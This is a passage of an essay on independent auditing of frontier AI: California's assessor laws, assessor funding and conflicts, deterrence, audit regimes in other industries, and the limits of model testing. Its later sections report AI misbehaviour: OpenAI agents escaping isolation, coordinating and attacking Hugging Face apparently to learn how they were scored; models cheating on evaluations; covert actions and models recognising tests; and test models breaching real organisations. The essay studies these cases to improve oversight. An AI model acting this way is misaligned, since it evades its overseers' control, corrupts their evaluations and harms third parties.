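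The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary credential for independent verification organisations, private AI assessors that the state recognises as expert. The law does not require developers to hire one. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text. The agency must write the criteria for the credential and consider technical expertise, methods, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under assessment. An organisation may accept market-rate fees from that company, but not a fee that depends on the result. The state can suspend or withdraw the credential for reasons such as a false statement or poor cybersecurity. Each organisation must report every year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding.

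A ban on fees that depend on the audit's result removes the most direct pressure on auditors, but a company that dislikes the result can still give its next contract to another auditor.

Nine days later, in *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), Newsom told the agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028, and to set up the auditor register by 1 December 2027 instead of 1 January 2029. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029, so registration will be open but optional for 13 months. Newsom also asked for recommendations by mid-November 2026 on whether large developers should have to host verification organisations on site.

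The software industry group BSA objected that SB 813 sets up a system for governing assessors before anyone has established where independent verification is necessary. It also warned that the state might favour particular methods too early. The second worry is reasonable, since a poor test with state approval could displace better ones. But if legislators had waited until they agreed on when to require audits, developers would have kept choosing assessors without rules on conflicts of interest.

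### The assessors that exist

Few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, tests whether models deceive their users or developers. Transluce, a non-profit lab, develops tools for studying how models behave. Each employs dozens of people at most, whereas the Big Four accounting firms together employ more than a million.

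Philanthropy pays for much of the non-profit work. In 2024 METR received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which gathers large donations for a few organisations at a time. Commercial firms can also raise money from investors. Irregular, a security company that tests models for leading developers, raised $80 million in 2025. Other firms, such as Schellman, come from cybersecurity and mostly assess whether a client's controls meet a published standard.

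Desai (2026), Schellman's chief executive, complains in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. She notes that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Her firm would gain from rules that favour accredited assessors, but she is right that these definitions are missing. She also writes that technical evaluators understand models while assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. A law that admitted only accountants, or only machine-learning researchers, would exclude some of the necessary skills.

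METR refused payment for its August 2026 report on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Refusing payment removed one reason to be lenient, but METR still needed OpenAI's cooperation to see what had happened and will need it again for the next model. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the new rules, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

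Assessors also depend on particular people inside a developer, who arrange access and explain the records. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed staff who dealt with outside evaluators. The dismissal is disputed, but whatever the reasons for it, an assessor who loses such contacts may learn less even if her contract hasn't changed.

Donors can bias an assessor too. Many fund this work because they fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, so an organisation that kept reporting that all was well might find it harder to raise money. This pressure towards alarm is useful for offsetting developers' influence, but it does not make the assessor independent.

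### Changing who pays and who chooses

The simplest way to prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor is for the state to assign auditors, as Gujarat did. The US Senate voted in 2010 to do the same for rating agencies by having a board choose which agency gave a complex bond its first rating. Congress reduced this to a study in the final law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the scheme. Opponents worried that agencies would have less reason to do good work if a board assigned them business, and that investors would treat an assigned rating as the government's own.

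Assignment has a more practical difficulty for frontier AI. Gujarat's auditors all measured the same few pollutants, so any of them could audit any plant. A lottery among today's AI assessors might send specialists in model deception to examine a company's defences against hackers. An authority would have to draw lots within each speciality, and some specialities may have only two or three assessors. Assignment would also remove only the bias that comes from developers shopping for lenient auditors. If auditors' scores still varied by 10 points because the criteria were unclear, whether a developer got a strict or lenient auditor would depend on luck.

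Pooled fees stop an auditor's income from depending on what she reports, and companies can set them up without a law. Siegel Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. The sums look manageable. If six developers each paid $3 million a year, the fund would have $18 million, slightly more than METR's 2024 grant. But if the fund is voluntary, a company that dislikes a report can stop paying. A developer that pays into the fund can also still decide what the auditor sees.

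Nicholas Garcia and Siegel Singh combine these ideas in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). They want Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that accredits auditors against minimum standards, collects fees from the industry and assigns an auditor to each audit. The government would oversee the auditing firms. The proposal is close to the Gujarat design but adds a licence for auditors.

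The fees would be opt-in, however, so the developers most in need of a strict auditor could stay out unless a law or a large customer made them join. Garcia and Siegel Singh also argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which is why they want private auditors to do the technical work. But the clearinghouse would answer to the government, and the PCAOB's past year suggests how quickly an administration can change an oversight body. An administration that wanted lenient audits could appoint people to the clearinghouse who would accredit lenient auditors. A fixed lottery and public records of every assignment would make that harder to hide.

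A body that oversees auditors needs less agreement in advance because it can start by checking who paid the auditor, what the auditor saw, and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. AB 1405 gives California a basis for this oversight by requiring auditors to keep their documents for ten years. But the agency investigates when someone reports a violation and, unlike the PCAOB, has no duty to inspect auditors routinely. A lenient auditor on good terms with her client and staff may therefore never be investigated, because no one has cause to complain.

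In a September 2026 letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators made a simpler request, that developers give several evaluation groups the same access as the company's own safety staff and give each group full control over its report. If two auditors examined the same safeguards against the same criteria and published separately, outsiders could see roughly how large σ is. If the auditors agreed, readers could trust either of them a little more. If one gave a pass and the other a fail, the public would learn that the choice of auditor had decided the result, and a standard-setter would learn which words in the criteria needed a numerical definition.

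## What a company gains or loses by the result

A developer might change nothing even after two auditors agree that its safeguards are weak and publish their findings. Miranda Bogen led responsible AI strategy at Meta and now works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington advocacy group. She warned in September 2026 that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A finding is much more likely to change a company's conduct if the company stands to gain or lose by it. The company may face a fine or lose an audit-dependent entitlement, which is something it can have only if it passes, such as public payment, membership of a trade body, insurance or protection in court.

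### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in 1968. Let *g* be what a company gains from a lapse, *F* the penalty, and *p* the probability that the company has to pay it. A company that cares only about money will avoid the lapse if *pF* > *g*.

The chance that a lapse is penalised, *p*, depends on the authority as well as the auditor's skill. If the auditor finds and reports half of all lapses, and the authority penalises one in five of those, *p* is 0.1 and the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain from a lapse to outweigh it.

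Suppose a developer would gain $5 million by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests, and *p* is 0.1. The table shows the expected loss under two kinds of fine.

| Developer's yearly turnover | Fixed fine of $1 million | Fine of 2% of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100,000 | $20 million |
| $20 million | $100,000 | $40,000 |

The fixed fine deters neither developer. Better auditing would not help, because even a developer certain to be caught would pay $1 million and keep $4 million. The 2% fine deters the large developer if *p* is above 2.5%, but it doesn't deter the small one, whose fine would be $400,000. Legislators can fix this by setting a minimum amount as well as a percentage.

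The condition leaves out the many engineers who would finish the tests without any threat, and the lapses that no threat can prevent because managers don't know about them. But it does show one advantage of audits over lawsuits. A company can't pay more than it owns, so the prospect of damages after a catastrophe may deter it too little. An audit can lead to a penalty for the lapse itself, which only has to outweigh what the company gained by it.

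Losing an entitlement works like a fine, with *F* as the entitlement's value. Since careful companies sometimes fail audits and careless ones sometimes pass, *p* is how much carelessness raises the chance of failing. If careful companies fail 5% of the time and careless ones 25%, *p* is 0.2.

### Hospitals that need Medicare

Few American hospitals could survive without Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. To receive its payments, a hospital must meet federal conditions on matters such as nursing and infection control. It can show that it meets them by passing either a survey by an approved private accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, or an inspection by a state agency.

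In a 2018 paper in the medical journal *BMJ*, Miranda Lam and colleagues used records of about 4.2 million Medicare patients to compare 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 hospitals that state agencies had surveyed.

| Within 30 days | Accredited | State-surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Died, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Died, surgical conditions | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmitted, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
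| Readmitted, surgical conditions | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Of these differences, only the one in medical readmissions met the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Patients rated the state-surveyed hospitals slightly higher. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those with other accreditors.

Both groups of hospitals had to meet the same federal conditions and would have lost the same payments for failing. The study therefore suggests that it matters little whether a private body or a state agency checks them. It can't show how hospitals would behave if no payment depended on the result.

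The wider literature is more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes, of which 15 reported a benefit, five reported no benefit, and none reported overall harm. But the studies that found lower death rates covered only two schemes, one American and one Danish. Some of them compared hospitals by how well they complied, and a well-run hospital would probably comply better and have a lower death rate whether or not accreditation helped.

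Medicare payment is so large that accreditors may hesitate to take it away. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2017 that about 350 hospitals kept full accreditation in 2014 while violating Medicare's requirements. Closing a town's only hospital could harm more patients than the violation did. So a very large *F* can reduce *p*, because hospitals know that the accreditor is unlikely to use it. Port authorities have an easier choice because detaining a ship is temporary.

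### Airlines that want to join

IATA, the main trade association of the world's airlines, requires its members to pass the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA). An outside team normally checks each airline every two years against several hundred standards, and the airline must correct every breach to join or stay on the IOSA register. Many non-members also apply because other airlines want to see a pass before they sell seats on a partner's flights.

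For 2024, IATA reported 0.92 accidents per million flights among airlines on the register and 1.70 among the rest. These rates come from a few dozen accidents worldwide, but IATA has reported lower rates for registered airlines for years.

The lower accident rate among audited airlines doesn't show that the audit halves the rate. An airline that already runs well can pass cheaply and has more reason to apply. Airlines off the register are more often small, and more of them fly in countries with weak regulators and poor airports. These differences would produce a gap even if no airline had changed anything because of an audit. A fairer test would follow the same airlines before and after their first audit and compare them with similar airlines that joined later.

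The register can still help an airline find a safe partner, because a pass is informative even if the audit only identifies the safe airlines without making any of them safer. In that case, it would be much less useful to a government that wanted to improve unsafe airlines. IOSA also builds on international standards that governments have largely written into national law, so its auditors did not have to invent their criteria.

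### Nuclear plants and their peers

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to review one another's plants. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years, and INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5. The reports are confidential, but at a yearly meeting INPO shows the industry's chief executives how the plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

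Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains why companies took this seriously. Another accident anywhere could have ended nuclear power in the United States, so every company had a stake in how the worst-run company operated. Most electricity companies were also regional monopolies, so they could share what they had learned without helping a rival. A chief executive at the bottom of the ranking had to face a room of people who knew the subject and had reason to be angry with him.

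Embarrassment did not always make a company improve, as Rees showed with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a damning letter to the company's leadership, and the two top executives soon left. Rees compared the NRC to a gorilla in the closet, because companies listened to INPO partly to keep the NRC away.

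His account is persuasive but rests on documents and interviews, with no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its own rules after 1979, so nobody can say how much of the industry's later improvement INPO caused. Like the nuclear companies, frontier AI developers are few and have reason to fear one another's accidents. However, they compete fiercely for customers and staff, and no American regulator yet licenses their models.

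### A chemical pledge without sanctions

The American chemical industry tried peer pressure with little enforcement. Its trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes of practice on pollution and safety and report their own progress. At first the programme required no outside audits, and the association did not expel members who fell short.

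In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, had cut toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used federal emissions records from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared plants of similar size in the same line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. A plausible reason is that a company with a bad record gained the most from the programme's reputation and lost nothing by ignoring its codes.

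In two 2013 papers covering 1988 to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that plants in the programme emitted about 16% more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside it, but had considerably fewer accidents. Perhaps members worked harder to prevent accidents because an explosion costs the owner money and makes the news, while a slow solvent leak often does neither.

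The association began to require certification by outside auditors in the following decade, too late for either dataset, so it is hard to tell from these studies what certification changed. The certificates cover a company's management system, so a company can earn one without showing that its plants emit less. Expelling members may matter more than certifying them. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes in 2003 and found that a forestry programme that expelled members for non-compliance tended to attract cleaner companies, while Responsible Care tended to attract dirtier ones.

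### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City has required yearly independent audits of some hiring software since July 2023, under Local Law 144. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the software.

The audit is mostly a prescribed calculation. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the software advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing each rate by the highest one gives an "impact ratio" of 1 for men and 0.8 for women. If the software scores applicants without selecting them, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

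Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratio. Federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but New York's law sets no minimum. An employer whose software advances women at a third of the rate it advances men complies with the law if it publishes the ratio.

Employers also largely decide whether the law applies to them. It covers software only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and disagree about whether the law applies. In 2026 the accounting firm PwC published an audit of a hiring tool while reserving the right to argue that the law doesn't cover the tool.

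For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for the required documents as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. The researchers could not call the others non-compliant, because an employer that publishes nothing may not use such software, may have decided the law doesn't apply, or may be breaking it. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, so the law changed at least one company's behaviour.

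Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8, and several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found that missing data on applicants' race and sex could often hide a ratio below 0.8. They also found employers replacing last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which makes it harder to see whether the software has improved.

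The deterrence condition helps explain why employers might not publish their results. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year. Publishing a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone suing the employer for discrimination, and Wright and colleagues note that such a case can cost far more than the fine. An employer may therefore lose more by publishing a bad ratio than by withholding it.

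The chance of a fine was also small. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The city had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). If all 17 were real, the city had found about 6% of them. At that detection rate, the expected fine for one violation that lasted a year would be at most about $32,000.

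Even this overstates the risk for an employer that publishes nothing, since all 32 companies had published an audit. The city otherwise waited for complaints, and 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full, but declined to create a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints.

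New York's experience shows that a precise calculation alone does little to make an audit effective. Legislators could also have set a pass mark or made the right to use the software depend on the result.

### Protection in court as a reward

Some states have begun to reward testing. From October 2027, a Connecticut law will let evidence of anti-bias testing count in discrimination claims over hiring software, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). This encourages employers to look for bias, unlike New York's law, which gives them a reason to avoid finding it.

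California considered a much larger reward in SB 813, the bill that became its law on credentials for AI assessors. The March 2025 version would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model certified by a state-designated private body, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). By May, certification only created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). To win, an injured person would still have had to prove that the developer was careless, even though the developer held most of the evidence.

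Legislators later dropped the presumption too. Under the final text, which GovBuddy reproduces, the fact that an audit took place in accordance with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A lawyers' guide on Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause does not require the developer to have passed the audit, so a bad report might also help the injured person show that the developer knew about a problem.

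There is a good case for giving audited companies some reward. Audits are voluntary in California, and few companies would pay for a thorough one that could only hurt them in court. But a reward changes how companies behave only to the extent that the audit can distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

Suppose protection in court is worth $100 million to a developer, and careful testing costs $5 million. If careful developers pass the audit 95% of the time and careless ones 35%, testing raises the expected reward by $60 million, so the developer will test. If the criteria are so weak that careful developers pass 98% of the time and careless ones 97%, testing adds only $1 million, and a developer that cares only about money will skip it. That developer will still have a 97% chance of getting the protection, which would make it harder for the people it injures to win compensation.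 A pass rate that high is realistic, since the firm behind the Jensen Farms audit passed more than 97% of its clients.

The final wording limits this danger, because a court can give a weak audit little weight. How much danger remains depends largely on which standards California identifies. The law tells the state to consider existing ones, and the guide on Mondaq says companies may be able to reuse audits against ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard. A developer sued over a chatbot's dangerous medical advice could then show the jury an audit of its policies and records. The injured person's lawyer would have to explain that the auditor may never have tested what the chatbot tells patients.

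## What auditors can establish about frontier AI

That lawyer would be asking the jury to distinguish the claim that the developer followed its policies from the claim that its chatbot gives safe advice. An audit could also address the narrower claim that a particular safeguard works, such as a filter that blocks questions about overdoses. Auditors can check a company's conduct fairly well today. They can often prove that a safeguard fails but rarely that it works, and there is no accepted way to measure whether a model is safe.

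### Conduct, safeguards and safety

Suppose a developer promises to finish testing a model for knowledge of biological weapons before releasing it. An auditor can compare the dates in the test logs with the release date, and ask several engineers separately who approved the release. She can also rerun some of the tests to check the scores the company reported. Two auditors with the same access should mostly agree on these findings. The main weakness, which Boeing's missing bolts exposed, is that an auditor can't find a record nobody made and won't ask about a model nobody has mentioned to her.

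An auditor can also judge whether a developer's tests made sense. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain, it retrained a copy for harmful tasks to see how dangerous others could make the model. METR (2025) reviewed the method and results and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI decided what kinds of recommendations were in scope, and METR needed OpenAI's approval for its text.

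People test a safeguard by trying to defeat it. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. The public therefore has good evidence that the monitoring had weaknesses at the time of the review, but has only OpenAI's word for the fixes.

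A single hole is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail. If the two researchers had found none in three weeks, they would have shown much less, because other people or a longer search might still have found one. The rule of three doesn't help here, because attackers look for the weakest point instead of trying requests at random.

Two teams that search separately for flaws can estimate how many they have both missed. Suppose one team finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, so it probably found about 40% of all flaws, which would put the total at about 20. The teams found 14 between them, which leaves about 6. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate of missed flaws is probably too low, because a flaw that is hard for one team to find tends to be hard for the other.

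The question of whether a model is safe is much broader, because it covers everything anyone might do with the model and everything the model might do by itself. Developers try to answer it with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. For example, a company may argue that its model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, that a monitor would catch any attempt, and that staff could then shut the model down in time. Auditors can examine the evidence for each step, but they have no test for whether the steps cover every route to a disaster, and competent auditors might disagree about it. They can honestly report, at most, that they found no fault in the argument.

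### Four levels of assurance

How much an auditor can establish also depends on how long the audit lasts and what she is allowed to see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. A level describes how confident the auditor can be in her conclusion, so in principle she could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level and length | Access | What the auditor does | What she can detect | Ready (estimate from January 2026) |
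|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: a few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous abilities; asks key staff about who decides what | Dangers that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate: months at least | Part of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; past incidents; staff in several departments | Repeats some of the company's own tests; checks that customers get the model she audited | Sloppiness; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice where she looks | Early to mid-2026 |
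| AAL-3, high: several years | Every model in full; any system, process or decision | Monitors automatically; reviews major decisions as the company makes them | Most concealment; large training runs the company did not disclose | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high: continuous | All of that, plus logs that reveal tampering | Inspects sites without notice; examines hardware; works alongside other independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Possibly late 2027 |

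The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume someone invests heavily and soon. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They guess that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more.

An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields wouldn't call this an audit. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence she has gathered herself, but she still assumes that her samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving her, so a developer that behaved as Volkswagen did could pass both levels. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where governments that distrust each other verify compliance with a treaty. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need something similar for AI.

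The paper gives an example of what an auditor might conclude at each level. At AAL-1, she might report that she found no evidence in three weeks that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, she might report that she reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, she can vouch that there were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. At AAL-4, she can confirm that the company kept to agreed restrictions, and her conclusion would hold even if the company had tried hard to cheat.

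Auditors reach much firmer conclusions at AAL-4 than at AAL-1, but mostly about the company's conduct. An AAL-4 auditor will establish almost beyond doubt that the company complied with the agreed restrictions, even if those restrictions are too weak.

A company can also refuse access. Brundage and colleagues say that if it has no good reason to refuse, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, and count the refusal against the company. This keeps a company from earning a clean report by hiding the worst part of its business. But someone has to decide which reasons are good, and a company that cites trade secrets may have a legitimate concern or may be making an excuse.

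### Right about a part, wrong about the company

An auditor can describe everything she examined correctly and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. It can happen when she audits only the most visible or best-behaved system. Suppose a developer has 50 systems, one of which is dangerous, and the auditor has time to examine ten. If she picks them at random, she has a one-in-five chance of examining the dangerous one. If the company suggests the ten, her chance may be close to zero. Even if nobody means to deceive her, staff will naturally offer the systems they have documented best.

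Configuration drift, in which a system's settings change over time, puts a finding out of date soon after the audit. Even on the day of the audit, the finding can be wrong about the version on sale if the auditor tests a copy with different settings.

An auditor who tests a model by itself will sometimes underestimate or overestimate the risk of the system that uses the model. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still contribute to harm as part of an agent that uses many tools over several days. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even if the model has worrying abilities.

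The last form concerns security. A company may protect its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed on an internal server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested. This danger is realistic because thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

The paper's remedy is to audit the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. This is sensible, but it makes the job much larger. The auditor then needs people who understand model training, data-centre security and corporate governance, and few organisations have all three.

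### Why a model test proves less than a product test

When a technician tests a lift with a quarter more than its rated weight, they know that ordinary use won't strain the brake more. Nobody knows the equivalent load for an AI model. If one team gets a model to complete 2 of 20 trial cyberattacks, a better-equipped team might get it to complete 9. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and only asked them questions. Testing a model that people use as an agent this way would probably underestimate what it can do.

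A successful attack shows that a model can do what the testers were trying to make it do, but after a failed one, it remains unclear whether the model couldn't do it or the testers didn't know how to get it to. Tests can therefore give a government good grounds for stopping a release, but weaker grounds for permitting one.

Models may also recognise that they are in a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research built tests for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They then trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about rules against such behaviour before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns that the results may be distorted if the models had become better at recognising tests.

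Suppose the trained o3 recognises a share *q* of the tests and always behaves well in those. Its rate of covert actions in the other tests is then 0.4% divided by 1 − *q*. If it recognises half of the tests, that rate is 0.8%, and if it recognises nine in ten, it is 4%. At about 97%, the rate would be 13%, and the training would have achieved nothing. The real effect of recognising tests is probably far smaller than in that extreme case, but nobody can tell from the 0.4% alone.

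In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people managed 92%. Newer models may well do better. But a model that recognises a test may not behave differently. When Transluce varied who the user seemed to be in its September 2026 experiment, the differences in behaviour were small on average. That is mildly reassuring about ordinary tasks, but auditors worry most about rare, serious misbehaviour, which an average can hide.

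The third difficulty is scoring. METR summarises a model's abilities by its time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to the success rates, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. In June 2026 METR published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model had cheated by exploiting a flaw in the test.

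If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, the length of a working week, whether it applied to GPT-5.6 Sol would depend on how cheating is counted. Neither way of counting is obviously right. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the work, though it may have been able to, and finding flaws in a test is also a worrying skill. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the upper estimate is largely extrapolation. A standard-setter could at least set the rule for cheating in advance, which would bring different auditors' results closer together.

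### The Hugging Face attack

The most serious failure that outsiders examined in 2026 happened in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

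Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit at first had two days on site for this review. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. To read all the material in eight-hour days, the three would have had to get through about eight messages or files a minute. They instead gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. OpenAI could also redact the report, so some critics said it was not independent.

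The public still learned far more from the review than it would have from a press release. But the researchers were investigating a known event, so they knew roughly where to look. An auditor who arrives before anything has gone wrong doesn't have that advantage.

A yearly audit of OpenAI's released products would almost certainly have missed the weakness. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final version could not have caught it, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells this kind of evaluation and hopes to expand it, but the argument is sound because the danger came from a model running inside the company.

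A yearly audit of the whole company might have done better. An auditor with permission to test the network could have checked on any day the system existed whether the isolated agents could reach one another. She would have done so only if a criterion required it or she thought of it herself. The agents' behaviour is harder to audit, because the models that joined the attack may not have existed at her last visit.

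METR had already studied this general danger. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the results of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside those companies might act against their developers' wishes. The assessment period ended on 16 March, and the attack followed in July. A pilot across four companies could hardly test every environment at each of them, so the attack is weak evidence against audits in general. It is better evidence that auditors need to do more than study the relevant risk a few months before an incident.

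California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That is one side's claim in a lawsuit, but if even a few of those incidents happened before July and OpenAI recorded them, an auditor could have learned a good deal just by asking for the incident log.

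### Tests that reached real targets

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. The incidents went back to April. A few days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that two outside testing partners had found cases of its models going beyond the intended limits of a test. It explained that testers sometimes lower a model's safeguards on purpose to measure what it can do. That is a good reason, but it means that a mistake in the set-up releases a more dangerous system than any customer could use.

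ITPro reported that misconfigurations by the security company Irregular led to incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. If so, the weakness lay partly with a contractor whose job was to make models safer. An auditor would have missed it by examining only the developer's own staff and systems, or by taking the involvement of an outside tester as a good sign.

Timing would also have been a problem. Anthropic's disclosure came less than four months after the earliest incident, sooner than an auditor who visits once a year would find the average lapse. And someone can misconfigure one test and set up the next one correctly a day later, so an auditor would have to be there on the right day to see the error itself.

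She could have looked for a missing precaution instead. Suppose a rule required that, before any test with lowered safeguards, someone who had not set up the test confirm that the model couldn't reach the public internet and sign a record. A yearly auditor could check the whole year's records in an afternoon. She could also pick a few tests and try the barriers herself, in case people had signed without looking. A yearly audit could therefore have reduced the number of misconfigured tests if somebody had written the rule before the accident.

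### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor who stays for months is more likely to ask about such things. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time and results |
|---|---|---|
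| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
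| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour are good enough and cover enough | Six weeks from early December; a public report; a further assessment of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings published along the way |

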